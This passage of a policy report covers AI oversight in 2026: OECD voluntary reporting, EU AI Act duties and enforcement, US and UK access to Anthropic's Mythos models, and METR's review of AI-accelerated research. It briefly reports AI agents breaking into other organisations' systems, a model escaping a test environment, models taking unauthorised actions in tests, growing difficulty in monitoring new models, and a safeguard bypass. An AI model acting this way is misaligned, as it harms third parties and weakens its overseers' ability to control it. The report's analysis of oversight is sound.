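More than 50 organisations pledged to use version 2.0 of the reporting form. By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 35 reports under that version, but only 21 came from organisations that had pledged. The other 14 came from organisations that had not, including Anthropic. Sixteen of the 25 first-round participants reported again. The other nine had reports more than a year old, although the OECD requires a new one every 12 months.

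France went from no reports in the first round to ten in the second, probably because of its G7 presidency. Japan's high participation in 2025 may likewise have reflected its role in starting the process. The OECD may therefore find it hard to maintain participation when a less interested government chairs the G7.

Among the frontier developers, participation looked like this:

| Developer | First round | Version 2.0, by 30 November 2026 |
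|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Amazon | Reported | Pledged, no report |
| Mistral AI | No report | Pledged, no report |
| Meta, xAI | No report | No report |
| Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI | No report | No report |

Chinese companies are probably ineligible. An organisation has to be in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, or that has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China appears to meet none of these conditions. Bogen and colleagues list 13 further countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose companies were ineligible or might be, including Kenya, which belongs to the Network, and the United Arab Emirates, where the Technology Innovation Institute develops models.

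Meta and xAI are American companies and could have reported. They are willing to disclose some information, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that both published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Those deadlines probably influenced them more than the OECD's invitation did. The institute adds that companies' frameworks still sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits, so a legal deadline does not guarantee a good framework.

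The OECD's second analytical review will draw on reports submitted by 1 September 2026. The OECD had apparently not published it by the end of November. The first review came out a little over five months after its submission deadline, and a similar delay would put the second in February 2027. Some of the reports in it will cover the second quarter of 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI released their latest models.

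### Is voluntary reporting worth having?

Supporters can point to how little work the framework requires. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the original form took three to four hours to complete. Even if gathering the information takes several times longer, this is less work than testing a frontier model, and it requires no new law. The framework has also attracted a wider range of firms than the Seoul commitments.

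A shared form can also help firms learn from each other. In the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), a manager at the Japanese telecoms company NTT describes AI risk management as an area for collaboration rather than competition. Participants told the OECD that filling in the form had made their technical, legal and executive teams talk to each other. Business at OECD, which represents industry at the OECD, supports the framework in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) as a way to make companies' practices comparable across countries.

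This case is fairly strong for smaller firms. A hospital choosing between two suppliers of medical software may find no other public account of how either handles errors. But a frontier developer usually already publishes a safety framework and system cards, so its OECD report adds less. The framework therefore provides the most new information about companies whose models are least likely to pose severe risks.

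For frontier AI, the main objection is that the form collects descriptions of what companies do and almost no evidence about their models. For example, a government may want to know whether a new model can break into a company network. The report may show that the developer tests for cyber capabilities, has a threshold and works with an outside evaluator, but all of that could be true whether or not the model can break in. The government would still need test results, and the form collects links to those only if the company has chosen to publish them. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must by law report to the AI Office, which can ask for more information.

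It is also unclear whether voluntary reports put much pressure on companies to improve. First-round participants strongly objected to any ranking, arguing that it would penalise honesty and discourage firms from taking part. The objection is reasonable because, as long as nobody checks the answers, a ranking would reward impressive descriptions and place a firm that admitted a weakness below one that hid it. But Bogen and colleagues point out that companies with better practices gain little reputation from reporting if readers can't tell them apart from the rest. Checking a few answers in each report, such as whether the named outside testers really had access before release, would make comparison fairer. It would cost the OECD more and might drive some companies away, but it would provide some evidence that did not depend entirely on the company's word.

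## The European Union's compulsory reporting to the AI Office

A developer that offers one of the most capable AI models in the European Union must report on that model to the AI Office, whereas answering the OECD's questionnaire is voluntary. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

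### Which models the duties cover

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that come specifically from the most advanced capabilities. A model can fall into this category because of the computing power used to train it or because the Commission designates it.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text of the law from July 2026, sets the compute threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The Act presumes that a model trained with more than that has systemic risk. Training compute is commonly estimated as 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For example, an imagined model called Heron, with 100 billion parameters and 15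 trillion training tokens, would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, 10% below the threshold. But the Act counts cumulative compute, so if training Heron to use tools takes another 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes, so the two weeks can begin before training has finished. A developer can contest the presumption, but its argument must be based on the model's capabilities, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

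The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. The Commission considers that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents. Designation can therefore cover models that are more capable than expected from their training compute, but the Commission has to notice them first.

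### What a developer has to hand over

The Act states most of these duties in general terms, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) ("the Code") gives the details. Independent experts wrote the Code in working groups whose chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and that Meta is the most prominent company that has not. Meta has the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way, and the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

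A signatory first needs a safety framework that sets measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and the reassessment must cover any cases in which the company did not follow its own rules.

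The second document is the Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the developer must justify why the risks are acceptable and identify the conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer must also include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, explain how it drew out the model's abilities, and attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official can use the samples to check whether a model really failed a task or only ran into a fault in the test computer. The report must also describe how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months. The OECD's form mostly leaves out this information.

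A developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The developer must then update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the original justification, it must complete a new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. It must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

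Developers may redact a Model Report only where national security laws require it, but some of those laws are outside the EU's control. If the United States classified the results of testing a model for biological weapons risks, for instance, an American developer might have to leave them out, and the AI Office would lack some of the most important information.

The Code also requires developers to have a model evaluated before release by outsiders who do not depend on them financially or otherwise. These evaluators should get enough time (20 business days is adequate for most tests) and, where appropriate, a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. A developer can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process. It can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business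 days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The developer chooses the evaluators, so the AI Office needs to watch for developers that pick undemanding ones.

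### When something goes wrong

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code turns this into fixed deadlines, which depend on the type of harm:

| Harm that the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
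| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and it can be extended in exceptional circumstances. A developer has to report even if it only thinks it reasonably likely that its model caused the harm. Developers have more time to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because an attack or a power failure can spread while officials wait.

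The initial report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The root cause analysis can come later. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Reporting does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

There is no separate deadline for reporting near misses. A developer must update its Model Report if a near miss undermines its case that the model is safe enough, and it must mention related near misses in any incident report. But if a developer stops a dangerous agent just in time and decides that its safety case still holds, it apparently doesn't have to report the event, although regulators could learn a lot from it.

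### Heron's first year

Suppose that Heron's developer has signed the Code, takes all the time allowed and plans from the start to exceed 10²⁵ operations. The documents would move like this:

| Date | Event | Who receives what |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The developer reserves the computing power | Nobody yet |
| 18 January | Deadline for notification | The Commission receives the notification |
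| 15 February | Deadline for confirming the framework | The AI Office receives it unredacted by 22 February |
| 3–28 May | Outside evaluators test Heron | The evaluators get access to the model |
| 14 June | Heron goes on the market | The AI Office receives the Model Report |
| 6 September | The developer learns that an agent running on Heron broke into a shipping company's network | Nobody yet |
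| 11 September | Deadline for the initial incident report | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities receive it |
| 9 October | Deadline for the first update | The same authorities receive it |
| 20 October | The developer resolves the incident | |
| 14 December | Six months since release | The AI Office receives an updated Model Report |
| 19 December | Deadline for the final incident report | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities receive it |

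If the break-in had also permanently disabled a port's control systems, the initial report would have been due on 8 September. The developer might also have to update its Model Report well before December, because a serious incident can undermine the case the developer made in June. The public would see at most summaries of the framework and the Model Report, without commercially sensitive details. No government outside the EU would automatically receive any of these documents, even if the shipping company were in Singapore.

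### What the Commission can do

Christoph describes what the Commission can do if the documents are missing or unconvincing. The Commission can require any developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through an API or to the source code. Draft procedural rules would extend this access to model weights and the computers that host the model, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission can also interview company staff during an investigation.

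The Commission can then require the developer to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. It may first hold a structured dialogue in which the developer offers commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million, since 3% of that is only €3 million. The Commission imposes these fines directly, which avoids the uneven enforcement that Christoph describes in EU privacy law, where 27 national authorities share the work.

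The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, left this system in place. The European Commission's text of Article 51 shows no amendment to the compute threshold. The Omnibus postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also gave the AI Office more to supervise. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office now also enforces rules for AI systems whose provider makes the underlying model, and for those built into very large online platforms and search engines.

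### The scientific panel and its alerts

A panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in summer 2026, advises the AI Office and national authorities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the governance report by Qiao and colleagues, chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The panel's most important instrument is the "qualified alert", a formal, reasoned warning about a model. An alert can lead the Commission to evaluate the model directly, or to designate it as having systemic risk even if the developer never notified the Commission. For example, if a small company released an agent with dangerous hacking skills after training it with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the compute presumption would not apply, and an alert would be one way to bring the model under the stricter duties.

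A qualified alert goes to a regulator with powers to act on it, whereas the UN's scientific panel can only inform governments. But the Commission decides whether to follow an alert. For closed models, most of the evidence the experts need is with the developers or in confidential reports to the AI Office. Without access to those reports, the experts would probably have to rely on published tests.

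### How the Commission has used its powers

Before August 2026, the AI Office discussed risk management with developers in technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission still calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

The Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, just three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Christoph had argued in May that a broad round of requests like this would set a routine and reveal gaps early, whereas waiting for a failure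 would make the Office look purely reactive.

The next requests did respond to failures. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, explains that the companies had volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission further asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

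On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open the same month. By then, the Commission had announced no fines or recalls, and apparently no compulsory evaluation of a model.

An investigation would also have to settle whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies could argue that the main duties concern models on the market. The Commission could reply that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, which covers a model's whole life, including development before release. The Commission's position seems better suited to the Act's purpose, since a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale.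 But the Code is not law, and a court might read the Act more narrowly.

### How good the frameworks are

The value of compulsory reporting also depends on the quality of what companies report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The team scored each framework on every criterion, and accompanied each of the 780 scores with quotations from the framework, its reasoning and a suggested improvement.

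The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in use. The gap between the median and this combined best practice was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most had almost nothing on how they would find unforeseen risks.

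The governance score partly measures transparency towards outsiders, including governments. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development. A government that receives such a framework can't tell in advance what the company will do, or show afterwards that it broke a promise. The Seoul promise to share sensitive details with governments has the same weakness.

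Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, not actual practice, so a careful company with a short document could score badly, and Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it manages a third of its risks. The scoring also involved judgment, and some companies have since rewritten their frameworks. Still, the scores show that in 2025 even the best-scoring company had made only a limited set of clear promises that an outsider could hold it to.

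The Code addresses some of these problems. It requires measurable risk tiers, and the AI Office sees the full framework, not only the public version. But each developer still sets its own tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable. Two companies could therefore report honestly on equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions about whether they are safe to release. The AI Office would have to challenge the more lenient judgment, which requires staff who understand the tests.

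### Staff and access

Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough of these people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. Fortune reported a few days later that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, and Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. These figures may overlap. The UK AI Security Institute, which does not regulate companies, had more than 100 technical staff in April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The institute can also pay above standard government rates, while the AI Office has rigid pay scales and has lost candidates during months of paperwork. The think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by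 2030.

If ten developers each released four new leading models a year, the AI Office would receive 40 Model Reports, or almost one a week, each containing the results of many tests. It would also receive updates, frameworks and incident reports. Forty people could read all of these, but could repeat at most a few of the tests.

The Commission also used to lack the power to insist on access to models. In spring 2026, the British institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview while the AI Office was still in talks with the company. Agence Europe quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, as saying that access would become mandatory in August where necessary. Mandatory access closes part of the gap, but a Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, and some of the most capable models are for internal use. According to The Decoder, EU guidelines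 count internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there. A model that a company uses only for research in California might meet neither condition.

The objection therefore applies more strongly to the power to evaluate models than to the power to request information. Sending questions to 30 companies takes few people, and the companies must do the work of answering. The Code also makes developers run and pay for most of the tests, so the Office can supervise far more models than it could test itself. The law may already have made companies more forthcoming. Euronext reports that Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before these became public, although the enforcement powers had not yet taken effect.

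But without the capacity to test, the Office has to take much of what it receives on trust. In November, three civil society groups and several researchers wrote in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. If Heron's developer, for example, left out the tool training and reported 9 × 10²⁴ operations, Heron would stay below the threshold, and the Office would probably need the data centre's records to discover the omission. Even a few surprise evaluations a year would give developers a reason to report accurately, and the Office could run them with its present staff if it used outside experts.

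### Passing findings to other countries

The other common doubt is whether what the AI Office learns can help anyone outside the EU. Developers hand over unredacted reports partly because the Office must keep them confidential. Article 78 of the Act, which the Code refers to, protects information such as trade secrets and source code. If Heron's report showed that a simple trick disabled its safeguards, an AI Office official could not just send the relevant pages to counterparts in Tokyo.

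Article 78 still allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries where necessary, if the two sides have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The main obstacle is the lack of such agreements, and the EU could negotiate one with Japan or Canada, for example. The Office can also discuss testing methods without naming a company, as it already does in the Network. Developers remain free to send the same Model Report to other governments themselves.

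A harder problem is that this exception covers regulators, while the bodies abroad that know most about frontier models, such as the British and American institutes, test models but do not regulate them. It is unclear whether they would qualify, even though they could make better use of a Model Report than most regulators. An agreement that left them out would send the information to authorities that might lack the expertise to act on it.

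## Who was allowed to test Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell openly. The European Commission could not demand access to models until four months later. Over the following months, Anthropic and the US government repeatedly changed who could use Mythos Preview and its successors. The UK AI Security Institute lost its early access in September and may have regained it in October. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited about five months for any access, and by then a newer model was out.

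### April: defenders first

Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview could find security flaws better than most people and might make large-scale cyberattacks more likely, according to The Decoder. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a law firm's analysis, repeats the claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start on repairing such flaws before attackers could exploit them. Twelve American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, got access, as did about 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. The head start was probably short, since CMS mentions fears that open-weight models could catch up within six months.

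Access to the model varied widely between governments. The UK institute tested it and published its results the same month. According to Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that "we've taken action based on our findings". Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in continental Europe. Only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. The Dutch agency told Politico that the impact of the flaws was "difficult to verify without technical details". ENISA would not comment on whether it was in contact with the company. The EU AI Office was in regular dialogue with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but did not answer when asked whether this included Mythos.

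Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the EU's AI Act, told Politico that Anthropic's main duties under the Act had not begun because it had not released Mythos on the European market. CMS was less certain, because the Act can also apply when people use a model's output in the EU, and someone could use Mythos from abroad to hack a European system. But CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market.

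The Decoder gives more weight to expertise. Anthropic had signed the Code, so it was not refusing to cooperate with Europe in general, but the EU had no testing body at the British institute's technical level. This plausibly explains who got access in April, but it can't explain why the same British institute, with its staff and reputation intact, did not get the next model in September.

### June: an order and a ban

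On 1 June the European Commission confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to the trade site PPC Land. The next day, President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. He had postponed the signing less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

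The order set up a voluntary system. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, runs classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). These benchmarks help decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, from another law firm, explains that a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

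A foreign testing institute would presumably count as a trusted partner, so it would get a model only after the US government had looked at it. If the developer wanted to release the model soon afterwards, the institute might have very little time to test it.

Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the Treasury, the NSA and NIST among the agencies that had 60 days to build the system. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the closest American equivalent of the UK institute. CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements. NIST announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The companies were to give it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI can publish what it finds, as it did with the UK institute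 on Kimi K3. The new order put the benchmarks for cyber abilities, the main concern with Mythos, under an intelligence agency that can keep the tests and results secret.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched two versions of a stronger model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was for everyone and passed questions on risky topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards removed and was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and several private groups helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards.

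Three days after the launch, the US government banned all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. US export rules can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Read literally, the ban also covered the British testers who had just helped check Fable's safeguards. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the letter imposing the ban came from the Commerce Department, which includes NIST and CAISI (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

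Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied with the directive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government how to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,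 but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It argued that recalling models over such a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

This account comes from Anthropic, which was hurt by the ban and had received the government's evidence only verbally. Even if the account is incomplete, the ban shows that the voluntary system of 2 June gave little protection to a developer that cooperated. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before release, yet the model was banned ten days after the order.

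Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that access to the models was restored in stages. On 26 June, Anthropic announced that it could release Mythos 5, but only to selected American companies and agencies. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the directive, and Fable 5 was available worldwide from 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about giving Mythos 5 to partners abroad. The EU had lost its newly agreed access to Mythos within days of getting it.

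To end the dispute, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request. Early access was voluntary under the order, but after June any developer could see that refusing might have consequences.

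Foreign testers eventually got access to Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which studies an incident during the UK institute's tests, confirms that the institute was testing the model by July.

### August: a testing framework without a public text

The administration had finished its framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models by early August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to discuss it on 4 August. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the government had not yet published the framework, and that the June order had indicated that some of the benchmarks would stay confidential.

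It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because they could help attackers or end up in a model's training data. These reasons apply much less to the general rules, such as how the government decides that a model is covered or what happens after a bad result. Without seeing those rules, officials in Tokyo or Ottawa can't tell what it means for a model to have been through the American review. ChinaTechNews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were also unhappy with the reviews, which they considered inconsistent.

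### September: the UK institute misses a model

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as having the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models the company had released. Only vetted users could get direct access to Mythos 5.1.

The Financial Times then reported that the UK institute had not received Mythos 5.1 before release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations had received it. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

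Pre-release access had let the institute test models during development as well as finished ones. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to systems at several stages of development, versions that were never public, early safeguards and internal security information. Anthropic said it had changed its defences in response to their findings. An institute that gets a model after launch can still find the same weaknesses, but people may already be exploiting them.

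ENISA started testing Mythos 5 that month, after months of talks. It did not have access to Mythos 5.1, so Europe's first hands-on evidence came from testing a model that Anthropic had already replaced. The tests could still be useful because Mythos 5 was extremely capable at hacking, and European agencies could learn how to run such tests before a stronger model arrived.

Anthropic did not explain why it had kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. Ticong reports that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after models took unauthorised actions, including in the British tests of Mythos 5. That may be the reason, but a general pause would not explain why comparable American organisations still had access.

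On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official said the aim was to make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners, and described this as the policy for "every new frontier model" because "they're American companies".

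The request also affected less specialised models. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises reports that the UK institute would not get these models until American authorities had tested them. All three were already public, so the institute had missed its chance to help change their safeguards before launch.

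The official's claim that this had always been the policy is hard to reconcile with earlier tests. The UK institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the June launch and GPT-6 Astra before its September release. The US government may have finished its own review of these models first, in which case the rule was the same and only the timing differed. But the British government seems to have had no public document that set out the rule in advance.

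### October and November: a partial return

The administration reversed the request within about three weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give the UK institute early access to their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, says that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to requests for comment. The UK institute has since published results from testing GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, so at least OpenAI appears to be cooperating closely again.

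Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It is not clear whether the UK institute tested the model before launch.

| Model and launch | UK AI Security Institute | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Tested it and published results that month | Talks; access agreed by 1 June |
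| Mythos 5, 9 June | Was testing it by July | ENISA began testing in September |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No access before release | ENISA had no access in September |
| Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Unclear | Unclear |

The October reversal again allowed companies to share their models, but it gave the UK institute no right to receive them. Anthropic could still decline, and the White House could repeat its request before the next launch.

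### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR, the American nonprofit evaluator, had much deeper access to Anthropic during the same weeks. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists METR as an external tester of how far the model could speed up AI research. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff also worked at the company on a broader study of that question. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reports that the staff conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

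AI that speeds up AI research matters to governments because it could bring dangerous capabilities sooner than they expect. An evaluator needs a company's records to tell how much faster the company is working than a year ago, because testing a finished model can't show that.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered the figure very uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

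Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that figure substantially uncertain. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and the causes simply add up, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists another central conclusion, that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

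METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

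The scientifically insignificant difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic apparently used a factor of two as an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, and also considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Someone reading only the public report would have thought Anthropic was more confident than it was.

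METR had criticised Anthropic before, so accepting access from a company evidently does not stop it from publishing unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected in particular to Anthropic's use of a survey about how much a model helped with research, because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed.

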